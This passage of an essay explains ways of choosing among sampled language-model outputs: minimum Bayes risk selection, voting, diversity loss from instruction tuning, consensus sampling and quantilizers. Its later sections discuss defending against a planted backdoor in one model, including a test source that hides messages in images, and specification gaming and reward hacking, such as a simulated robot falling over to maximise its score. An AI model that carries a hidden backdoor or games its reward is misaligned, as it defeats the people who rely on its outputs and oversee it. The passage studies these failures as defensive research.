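
### A language model as the utility function

For general instructions, a language model can act as the utility function. In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) used the judge model Prometheus 2, which scores a candidate response from 1 to 5 given the prompt and a reference answer. They sampled 30 responses per prompt from each of five Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and scored each response using the others as references.

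GPT-4o then evaluated the selected responses on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval (length-adjusted win rate, in percent) and MT-Bench (score out of 10). The table shows the average change compared with taking the most probable token at each step.

| Selection method | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| MBR with Prometheus | +3.6 | +0.28 |
| Prometheus without references | +1.7 | +0.13 |
| MBR with BERTScore | +1.5 | +0.08 |
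| MBR with ROUGE-1 | +1.3 | +0.11 |
| MBR with general-purpose embeddings | −1.4 | +0.03 |
| Longest response | −3.5 | −0.04 |

Prometheus evaluated responses more accurately when it had other samples to compare them with. The gains were largest for writing tasks and smaller for mathematics and coding. Wu and colleagues suggest that the embeddings did badly because they capture a text's general subject but miss small differences between similar responses.

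The choice of utility function again affected length. Prometheus selected slightly longer responses than the baseline, while the embeddings selected much longer ones. The instructions for Prometheus listed "depth, creativity, and level of detail" among the qualities to reward, which could explain why it selected longer responses. Length alone can't explain the benchmark gains, because choosing the longest response made the results worse. Other measured features, including vocabulary variety, reading difficulty and the use of lists, barely changed.

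When Wu and colleagues trained models to prefer the highest-scoring sample over the lowest-scoring one, the models learned the preference for length. Over three rounds, a 13-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval win rate rose from 8.2% to 15.3%, above the 13.6% that MBR selection achieved without this training. Its responses also grew longer with each round. Responses grew only slightly longer when the training used samples that Prometheus had chosen without references.

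Four volunteers compared 60 pairs of responses for each of the main experiments. They preferred the selected response in 18 pairs and the baseline in 10, and judged the other 32 equal. If people had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur nearly one time in five. The result for the trained model was much stronger, at 28 to 6. Wu and colleagues conclude from the human study that their method does not merely exploit the metric, but say that they did not study the biases of the utility function. The first comparison is too small to support that conclusion for selection alone.

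Pombal and colleagues found that Prometheus has the same problem as other metrics in translation. Using it to select Chinese-to-English translations raised its own average score from 3.54 to 4.06 out of 5 but lowered COMET from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.0. In further tests with Llama 3 as the judge, the prompt described the reference as the best possible answer from a human expert, although it was just another sample. If most samples contain the same error, a judge that follows this prompt would reward candidates for repeating it.

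### Do newer methods keep more detail?

In *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) tested five utility functions on English-to-German translation, with 256 candidates per sentence. Selecting with each function improved its own score more than the other metrics' scores. For example, selecting with BLEURT raised BLEURT by 7.4 points and COMET by 2.0 but lowered BLEU by 1.4. The COMET gain could reflect better translations or biases that the two neural metrics share.

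Soetedjo and colleagues' remedy treats the table of similarity scores between candidates as a noisy signal. It uses a standard technique from linear algebra to break the table into separate patterns, then keeps only the strongest one, two or three before averaging. With BLEURT as the utility function, keeping one pattern recovered 0.56 of the 1.4 BLEU points, while keeping two recovered 0.17. The method didn't help when BLEU was the utility function. They measured these effects with automatic metrics, so the results don't show whether readers would notice.

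This can smooth out erratic scores but can't restore a distinction that the utility function doesn't capture. If COMET scores 1970 and 1980 nearly the same throughout the table, the table contains almost no information about which year appears in most samples.

Some newer metrics score each candidate against the source and need no reference. They can be used instead of MBR selection, but they have their own biases. *Penalizing Length* (2025) compared their scores for pairs of translations of similar quality. CometKiwi scored the shorter one higher 60.4% of the time for translations into English, but 50.4% for translations from English. Metrics that use references were much less affected by length. *Watching the Watchers* (2024) reports that selecting translations with reference-free metrics improved quality for both masculine and feminine references, but that the effect on the quality gap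 between the two depended on the metric.

Older utility functions are also still in use. In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) drew 1,024 translations per sentence and used COMET-22, a 2022 version, both to select translations and for their main evaluation. They warn that gains measured this way may not carry over to other metrics. None of these newer studies counts wrong numbers and names separately, as Amrhein and Sennrich did, so they don't show whether recent versions of COMET have overcome that weakness.

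A program can check numbers separately, as it can when grouping answers, and discard samples whose numbers don't match the source. The simple check that Amrhein and Sennrich used wrongly flagged about 3% of numbers, for instance when "3 pm" became "15:00", so a practical version would need rules for such conversions. Such a check would have caught the wrong year in the sentence about the band, but it would have missed the seller's "not in stock", which contains no number to compare.

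## Is the blandness caused by the selection or by the model?

A selection method can only choose among the samples it receives. If all ten replies to a question are bland, every selection method will return a bland one, and minimum Bayes risk selection's tendency to pick typical samples will hardly matter. How much blandness selection adds therefore depends on how varied the samples are.

### Voting on open-ended answers

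Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) examined this in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*. They used 250 prompts in three tiers:

- 50 mathematics problems with exact answers
- 80 questions that need an answer in prose, nearly all from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions
- 120 open-ended requests, such as brainstorming and creative writing

Three small instruction-tuned models wrote 64 responses to each prompt. A program then selected from the first 1, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 of these. It grouped the responses by embedding similarity and returned the most central member of the largest group. For mathematics, it grouped the final answers and returned the most common one. GPT-4o-mini scored the prose from 1 to 10. The table compares a single sample with the best result at any number of samples, averaged over two runs:

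| Tier | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (% correct) | 59 → 74 | 23 → 52 | 19 → 29 |
| Prose answers (1–10) | 6.36 → 6.56 | 5.79 → 5.92 | 6.21 → 6.54 |
| Open-ended (1–10) | 7.62 → 7.91 | 7.83 → 8.12 | 7.92 → 8.10 |

Voting raised scores by 10 to 29 percentage points on mathematics, but by at most 0.30 points on open-ended requests. These scales aren't directly comparable. Voting closed 37%, 38% and 12% of the gap to a perfect score on mathematics, and 12%, 13% and 9% of the gap on open-ended requests.

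Even the small gains are probably overestimated. The options include using a single sample, so the best result can't fall below the single-sample score, and even a useless method would tend to show a small gain. At a fixed 64 samples, Qwen gained 0.24 points on open-ended requests (95% interval 0.05 to 0.44), but with fewer samples the interval included zero. On a larger set of 200 mathematics problems, Qwen gained 8.5 percentage points with 32 samples (interval 4.0 to 13.0).

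Ahmed and Elafifi think a better selection rule would have had few better texts to choose from. When they skipped the grouping and returned the most central of all 64 responses, the scores barely changed. When they asked "Should I buy a horse?", all 64 responses opened the same way and differed only in which factors they listed.

### Base models write more varied responses

To see where the similarity came from, Ahmed and Elafifi compared Qwen2.5-3B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. On a typical open-ended prompt, the largest group contained 38% of the base model's samples and 97% of the instruction-tuned model's. For an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, it contained 100%, so using a larger model didn't seem to make the samples more varied, though they checked this on only 20 prompts.

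The contrast may be smaller than these figures suggest. Ahmed and Elafifi report eight samples per prompt for this comparison, but the median share over 120 prompts can't be 97% if every share is a multiple of one eighth. A share of 97% would match 62 samples out of 64, so the shares may come from sets of different sizes. The grouping rule also divides the samples at the largest gap between distances, however large or small the distances are, so one strange response among 64 moderately varied ones could leave a group of 63. Ahmed and Elafifi report that a fixed distance threshold led to the same findings.

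Responses selected by voting on the base model's samples, even if those samples are more varied, scored below a single response from the instruction-tuned model. The base model's responses were much worse to begin with. Part of the gap may be due to format, because the base model received its prompts without the usual chat template.

Raising the temperature of the instruction-tuned model from 1.0 to 1.5 didn't help either. It lowered the quality of a single sample by 0.81 points, and voting then recovered only 0.17. The voted answers were still 0.64 points worse than a single sample at the original temperature (interval 0.37 to 0.93). *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier research that similarly found higher temperatures increased incoherence more than novelty.

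### Why does instruction tuning narrow the outputs?

Instruction tuning usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. Preference training then makes responses that raters like more probable, and reinforcement learning may follow. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the effect of each stage in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, using 7-billion-parameter versions of the open model Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. They drew 16 samples per prompt and calculated the average distance between the samples' embeddings. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

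| Version | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Direct answers | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The reasoning version was trained on responses from only two other models, while the direct-answer version was trained on a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues think this explains why the reasoning version lost more diversity in the first stage. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sources, though, because the direct-answer version started from the fine-tuned reasoning model. Versions trained with reinforcement learning alone kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average.

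Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct responses, 57% to 64% of the loss remained on mathematics, but less than 10% remained on one of the programming benchmarks. For stories, which have no correct answer, diversity fell by 63%, but a judge model preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

Voting also corrects less when a model's answers vary less. On grade-school mathematics, voting over 16 samples raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the reasoning model's by 0.4 points. But the reasoning model was already right 93% of the time, and the base model reached only about 80% with voting. On TruthfulQA, voting made all the models less accurate because their answers tended to agree on the misconception.

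#### Habits from the original training text

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that fine-tuning mostly exposes preferences that the base model already has. They asked the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to complete "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", and got varied comparisons, including a rubber band and a worm. When they added "Sure! Happy to help." before the prompt, 87 of 100 completions compared time to a river. The model was the same, but the prompt now looked like the start of an assistant's reply. Some of a base model's variety presumably comes from its ability to write in the style of many kinds of writer.

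Fortier and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on about 950 general examples and a few dozen metaphors. When one of the metaphors compared time to a sandwich, the model didn't learn the comparison, and 48% of its time metaphors were still about rivers. They conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one. Their results don't support so strong a claim, because the model did learn implausible metaphors that appeared five to seven times in the training data.

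Fine-tuning can increase variety as well as reduce it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can be either less or more varied than the data they should match, and that fine-tuning can correct both problems.

#### Do raters prefer familiar text?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose another cause, which they call typicality bias. If people find familiar text easier to read and more convincing, they will rate it higher than equally good but unusual text. Zhang and colleagues write the reward that a model learns from as

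reward = true quality + α × log(base model's probability)

where α measures how much raters favour text that the base model finds probable. Preference training maximises this reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the base model. The best solution is then

new probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

For equally good responses, the last factor is the same, so only the exponent changes their relative probabilities. If α equals β, training squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, just as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 does to token probabilities. The most probable of several equally good jokes then becomes even more probable, even if no rater thinks it is better.

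*Verbalized Sampling* tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Responses that a base model found more probable tended to get higher helpfulness ratings, and α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. This supports the hypothesis, but the clearer of two equally correct responses may be both more predictable and more useful, so some of the apparent bias may be a reasonable preference for clarity. The measured α also can't be used directly in the formula, because *Verbalized Sampling* measures it with probabilities per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole response.

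Typicality bias can't easily explain the narrowing in Olmo 3 that came before preference training. The bias may have contributed indirectly, since the example responses came from other models, which might already have learned raters' tastes.

### Do different models write the same things?

Pooling several models restores less variety if they all narrow towards similar responses. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that they often do. They drew 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended queries based on real conversations with chatbots. In 79% of the combinations of model and query, the average similarity between a model's own responses was above 0.8. Responses from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

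Jiang and colleagues give 0.1 to 0.2, the similarity of responses to unrelated queries, as a reference for the scale, but any two sensible answers to the same question will score higher than that. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Using responses from 43 of the original study's models, they compared pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question.

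Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model read the responses to a request for a metaphor about time and label what each one compared time to. Of 2,150 responses from the original models, 90.2% used a river, as did 80.5% of responses from 15 newer models. The rest used many other comparisons, such as a thief, a fire or a train. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and without a matched set of human responses, neither study can show how much of this repetition the models added.

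### Could embeddings miss differences that readers notice?

In the comparison by Schaeffer and colleagues, a river metaphor and a thief metaphor could score above 0.8 for similarity, so a program that groups responses at that threshold would treat some different ideas as the same. Ahmed and Elafifi acknowledge that their own measure can also group responses that share a template but differ in substance, so they treat their figures as an upper limit on how similar the content was. In the example about buying a horse, the choice of factors could matter more to a reader than the shared opening.

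The human ratings in *Verbalized Sampling* also suggest that embeddings don't always match what readers notice. Ordinary prompts produced stories with an embedding diversity of 22.2 and jokes with 30.0, so the stories were more alike by that measure. But people who rated pairs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar) gave the stories 2.74 and the jokes 1.83. They compared the stories by plot and the jokes by set-up and punchline, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, two jokes with the same punchline may seem identical to a reader even if their wording differs, and two stories in the same style can have quite different plots. Karouzos and colleagues found a similar mismatch using a model that detects contradictions. By that measure, the trained models' stories still differed in what happened, even though their embeddings had become more similar.

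The narrowing also appears when diversity is measured without embeddings, so it isn't just an artefact of them. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measures diversity by how predictable each response becomes once a language model is given the others. By this measure, diversity still fell at every stage from the base model to the final one. The human ratings of jokes and the labels for time metaphors also suggest a narrowing.

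### How much narrowing does selection add?

Suppose a model's most common idea appears in a fraction *a* of its samples. A user who gets one sample will see that idea with probability *a*, and a user who gets the winner of a large vote will almost always see it. The model accounts for *a* of the chance of seeing the idea after a vote, and selection adds roughly the remaining 1 − *a*.

If a = 0.97, selection changes the idea for only three users in 100, so it can't make the output much blander or much better. If a = 0.38, as in a typical set of samples from the base model, selection changes the idea for 62 users in 100.

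When a is high, voting can remove nearly all the variety between users, yet someone who sees only one response would hardly notice. If 80% of a model's time metaphors are about rivers, 200 of every 1,000 users who receive a single sample will read about something else, compared with about four of every 1,000 who receive the winner of a vote over 15 samples.

When the samples do vary, the selection rule determines which kind of answer is chosen. A vote keeps the most common idea, while minimum Bayes risk selection may prefer a compromise. A model asked to judge the samples could pick an unusual one, but *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites research in which a judge preferred typical AI style to less predictable human writing.

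Prompting can produce more variety without a higher temperature. Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling, which asks for several responses in one reply, with a probability for each. Averaged over the models they tested, this raised the embedding diversity of jokes from 30.0 to 62.5 and the human rating from 1.83 to 3.01. Simply asking for five jokes achieved most of this gain, with scores of 58.8 and 2.93. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that Verbalized Sampling did about the same as, or worse than, asking for many answers.

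If a program then applies consensus selection to the five jokes, it will return the most typical one and lose the added variety. Showing the user all five would preserve that variety. Ahmed and Elafifi raise a similar concern that when reasonable people disagree on a question, returning one answer from the largest group hides the minority view and doesn't show the user that there was a choice.

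## When is the typical output the safer choice?

Discarding unusual samples makes a model's output less varied, but it can also make the output safer. Suppose 2% of a model's replies are broken or harmful, 0.5% are exceptionally good, and the rest are ordinary. Suppose also that a broken or harmful reply is 10 points worse for the reader than an ordinary one, and an exceptional reply is 10 points better. Always returning an ordinary reply then avoids an average loss of 0.2 points per question and gives up an average gain of 0.05. If an exceptional reply is 100 points better instead, the missed gain rises to 0.5, and a random sample becomes the better choice.

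In general, discarding both kinds of rare reply helps when

share harmful × cost of harm > share exceptional × value gained

Consensus selection removes many rare failures, such as the copied and hallucinated translations that Müller and Sennrich counted. But it keeps harmful outputs when they are common. If 10% of samples contain a particular dangerous mistake, a majority of 15 samples will contain it only about once in 30,000 votes. If 70% contain it, a majority will contain it 95% of the time.

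The mistake can also be an omission. Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and only 30% of a model's replies mention a dangerous interaction. By the same arithmetic, the majority reply will leave out the warning 95% of the time. A rare correction of a false assumption, or a rare refusal to help with something harmful, is lost in the same way.

However, a program could look for warnings separately and add any plausible one to the selected reply, even if only two or three samples mention it. If missing a necessary warning is 99 times as bad as showing a needless one, a warning is worth showing whenever the chance that it is necessary exceeds 1%.

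### Accepting only what several models could have written

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir use agreement between models as protection against harm that nobody can detect by inspecting an output, such as a well-hidden security flaw in a long program. Their method, which Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, call consensus sampling, combines the probability distributions of k models. It is useful if at least s of the models are safe, even if nobody knows which ones. The procedure is:

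1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw a response from it.
2. Calculate the probability of that response under every model.
3. Accept the response with a probability equal to the average of its s smallest probabilities divided by the average of all k.
4. After a rejection, start again. After R rejections, abstain, which means returning no response.

With three models, two of which are safe, the rule treats three possible responses as follows:

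| Probability under each model | Average of the two smallest | Average of all three | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.09, 0.08 | 0.085 | 0.090 | 0.94 |
| 0.20, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.067 | 0.015 |
| 0.00010, 0.00009, 0.00008 | 0.000085 | 0.000090 | 0.94 |

The rule nearly always rejects the second response because only one model is likely to write it. It nearly always accepts the third, although that response is a thousand times rarer than the first. Unlike consensus sampling, a vote would almost never return such a rare response. If all the models gave a certain warning 5% of the time, in the same words, about 5% of the responses from consensus sampling would contain it.

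#### Why the risk has a limit

The chance of drawing a particular response in one round is its average probability over all k models. Multiplying this by the chance of acceptance cancels the average over all k, so the chance that a round returns the response is

average of its s smallest probabilities

This can't be larger than the average over any other group of s models, including the s safest ones. Adding up over every unsafe response shows that one round returns something unsafe no more often than the s safest models do on average. There are at most R rounds, so

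P(unsafe response) ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models

If two of three models each produce something harmful once in 100,000 responses, the chance of a harmful output with ten rounds is at most one in 10,000, even if the third model is always harmful. The argument works for any set of unsafe responses, so nobody has to define "unsafe" in advance.

To keep this guarantee, the program must sometimes abstain. It does so with probability (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the chance that a single round returns something. Z depends on how much the safe models overlap. Kalai and colleagues measure this overlap by taking the smallest probability that any safe model gives to each response and adding these up over all responses. The overlap ranges from 0 for models that never write the same thing to 1 for identical models. When more than half of the models are safe, Z is at least the overlap divided by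 s.

With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2, Z is at least 0.1. The program then abstains at most 35% of the time with ten rounds and at most 1% with 44. More rounds loosen the safety limit, but the risk can never exceed 1/Z times the average risk of the safest models, which in this example is at most ten times that average.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts, using two ordinary sources and a third that hid a message in every image. Choosing a source at random would return a hidden message a third of the time, but consensus sampling never returned one. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round and on none with four. This was an easy test because both ordinary sources drew from the same model and so overlapped completely.

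#### When good models don't overlap

Consensus selection will almost always reject a response that only one model can write, however good it is. Kalai and colleagues accept this drawback because "a lone 'genius' model could also be the malicious one". Their example is a US standard for generating random numbers that seemed the best-designed option when the government adopted it. Years later, it turned out to contain a deliberate back door.

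Safe models can also fail to overlap for trivial reasons. Suppose two models differ only in style. Wherever either of two words would do, one model picks the first word 80% of the time and the other picks it 20%. A text with one such choice has an overlap of 0.4. With 20 independent choices, the overlap falls to about 0.003. If the third model never writes anything the other two would, the program will abstain about 93% of the time, even with 44 rounds.

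Real models may do somewhat better than this, since a model often continues in the style a text began with. But Kalai and colleagues cite experiments that found very little overlap even between language models trained by identical methods. They expect more overlap when the form of the answer is restricted, as with yes-or-no decisions, chemical formulas or a person's name. For longer texts, they suggest steering all the models towards the style of one small, trusted model, for example by letting the large models supply only short hints.

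The guarantee also helps little if every model has the same fault, and models often share errors. If all of them give the same harmful response with probability 0.3, the rule accepts it every time it comes up. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect consensus sampling to work better against a fault someone has planted in one model than against prompts that make many models misbehave.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises the method for abstaining too often and proposes a version that always answers. After R rejections, this version goes back to the rejected responses that came closest to acceptance and returns one of them. Its risk is at most

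R × average risk of the s safest models + (1 − Z)^R × risk of the fallback response

The paper treats the second term as negligible, but it is negligible only if Z is large compared with 1/R. In the example with 20 choices of wording, the program would use the fallback 93% of the time, so the limit would be barely better than the fallback's own risk. Removing abstention helps least when the models overlap least, and the original method abstains most often in those same cases.

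### Choosing at random from the better ordinary actions

Sometimes the danger comes from the score a program uses to choose, rather than from any one model. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a program that maximises its stock market profit, with no penalty for causing a crash. If the most profitable plan would crash the market, the program will choose it.

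Jessica Taylor proposed an alternative called a quantilizer. It needs a score and a distribution of ordinary actions, such as the things people do in that situation, weighted by how often they do them. The program ranks these actions by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to how common it is. With q = 1, it imitates ordinary behaviour. As q approaches zero, it comes closer to always taking the ordinary action with the highest score.

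Let D(a) be the ordinary probability of action a and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q, so dividing by q makes their probabilities add up to 1. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let c(a) be any harm that the score leaves out, with c(a) never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

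Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of ordinary options, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour. If one ordinary trading plan in 100,000 would crash the market, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing it with each decision. This limit holds even if nobody knows in advance which plans are dangerous. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a related result for scores that are sometimes wrong. A program that picks at random among all high-scoring options loses little on average, as long as options with a corrupted score are a small fraction of the total.

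#### Why the mode has no such protection

The same calculation shows that always returning the most common output can be riskier than picking a random ordinary one. It raises that output's probability from D(a) to 1, so the expected harm can grow by a factor of 1/D(a). This factor is at most 2.5 for a short answer that has 40% of the samples, but it could be a billion for a long text, where even the most common output may have a probability of one in a billion. Stahlberg and Byrne found real examples of this danger in translation, where the most probable output can be empty.

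MBR selection is safer than searching for the mode because it can return only texts it has sampled. The chance that a text appears among N samples is at most N times its probability, so the expected harm from picking one of N samples is at most N times that of a single sample, even if the rule always picks the most harmful one. MBR selection will usually do much better than this limit when harmful texts are rare and unlike the others, but its formula does not guarantee this.

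#### Where quantilizers fall short

The bound depends on how harmful people's usual actions are, because a quantilizer can be up to 1/q times as harmful. MIRI also warns that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions often have very good or very bad results, and when a program uses one repeatedly. Suppose a program makes 20 choices in a row and picks each from the better half. Each choice on its own only doubles the risk, but if the harm depends on the combination, the factors multiply to 2²⁰, or about a million.

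*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) reports mixed results. In one of three simulated tasks, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but the score measured how far it leaned forward. A program that learned to maximise the score made the robot lean over and fall. Quantilizers trained to imitate only the highest-scoring human demonstrations outperformed the maximiser in all three tasks.

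The quantilizers had less success against plain imitation of all the demonstrations. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks, even in a pinball game where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey points out that the guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, whereas these programs had only learned to approximate one from a limited number of demonstrations.

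### Similarity as a restraint on a reward score

Best-of-N sampling is a mild form of maximisation. It returns the sample that a reward model scores highest, which may be one that the reward model overrates. To limit this risk, Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, choose the response with the highest value of reward + β × average similarity to the samples. A β of zero gives best-of-N, and a very large β gives minimum Bayes risk (MBR) selection, which uses similarity alone. With β = 0.5, a response with a reward of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.6 (total 1.10) beats one with 0.9 and 0.3 (total 1.05). In most of their tests, the combination did better than either method alone, as judged by a more accurate reward model, but the best β ranged from 0.05 to 20 and had to be tuned for each task. Ichihara,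 Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, showed that restraints of this kind amount to preparing for the worst error the reward model might make within a certain range. They also found that a simple restraint based on sentence length did as well or better, so similarity to other samples may not be essential. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the usual pattern in which best-of-N first improves and then gets worse as N grows. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes penalising responses that the original model is unlikely to write, and with this restraint performance keeps improving as N grows. Choosing at random among high scorers may help less, as *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found it only a modest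 remedy in robot-control models.

### Where do the harm and the value lie?

The essay *When to use quantilization* and Carey's paper work out which strategy has the best guarantee against the worst case. The answer depends on how much harm or value the score might be missing:

| What the score may miss | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Unlimited harm, limited value | Random choice among the better ordinary actions |
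| Limited harm, unlimited value | The top-scoring action, or a random ordinary one |
| Unlimited harm and unlimited value | A random ordinary action |

The most typical action isn't in the table because, in the worst case, the hidden harm could come from that action. Choosing it makes sense only with some evidence that typical outputs are safe for the task, and that evidence is stronger for some tasks than for others.

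#### Medical dosing

An unusual dose is much more likely to be a dangerous mistake than an insight. If nine of ten sampled answers give a dose of 50 mg for a drug and one gives 500 mg, the 500 mg answer probably has a misplaced decimal point, and discarding it protects the patient.

The typical dose isn't always the most cautious one, though. Suppose six samples recommend 50 mg and four recommend 25 mg because the patient has weak kidneys. Assume these shares are accurate probabilities, too low a dose does 1 unit of harm, and too high a dose does 5. Giving 50 mg then causes an expected harm of 0.4 × 5 = 2, and giving 25 mg causes 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The lower dose is better unless the chance that 50 mg is right exceeds five in six. This is the same calculation as MBR selection, but with a loss that measures harm to the patient instead of differences between answers. *Decision Theoretic Foundations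 for Conformal Prediction* (2025) similarly recommends more conservative interventions when the possible outcomes vary widely. The calculation can't help if none of the ten samples takes the patient's kidneys into account.

#### Translation

A translation can be only slightly better than a competent one, but it can be far worse. MBR selection suits translation because choosing a typical output avoids most of the harm and gives up little value. The exception is a sentence that most samples get wrong in the same way, for instance by missing a negation or mistranslating an unfamiliar legal term. In that case the correct translation is rare, and choosing a typical one could put a fluent but expensive mistake in a contract.

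#### Research ideas

A bad research idea usually does limited harm, but the value of a good one has no clear limit. Suppose it takes 1 unit of effort to assess an idea, and one idea in 100 is worth 1,000 units. Assessing 100 ideas takes 100 units and yields 1,000 on average. Keeping only the most central idea saves almost all of that effort, but many people in the field have probably already had that idea.

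The gain depends on recognising the good idea. If assessors would notice it only 5% of the time, the expected gain falls to 50, which is less than the cost. Rare ideas are therefore worth keeping mainly when a proof checker, an inexpensive experiment or an expert can separate the good ones from the bad. Without such a check, an unusual idea picked at random will nearly always be bad. The case for rare ideas is also weaker when trying them out is dangerous, because a bad idea could then do more harm than wasting effort.

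#### Creative writing

A weak story wastes only a few minutes of its reader's time, so choosing a typical one prevents little harm. Much of the value of fiction comes from surprise and from different readers getting different stories, so a quantilizer suits it better than consensus selection. A program could write 50 drafts, score them for quality, and return one of the best five at random. This would remove most of the bad drafts without giving everyone the same plot. The score would have to measure something other than typicality, or the best five would be the five most ordinary drafts.

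Even in creative writing, how much risk originality justifies depends on the reader. In a bedtime story for a small child, one frightening passage can outweigh the pleasure of an original plot, so a parent may well prefer the typical story.
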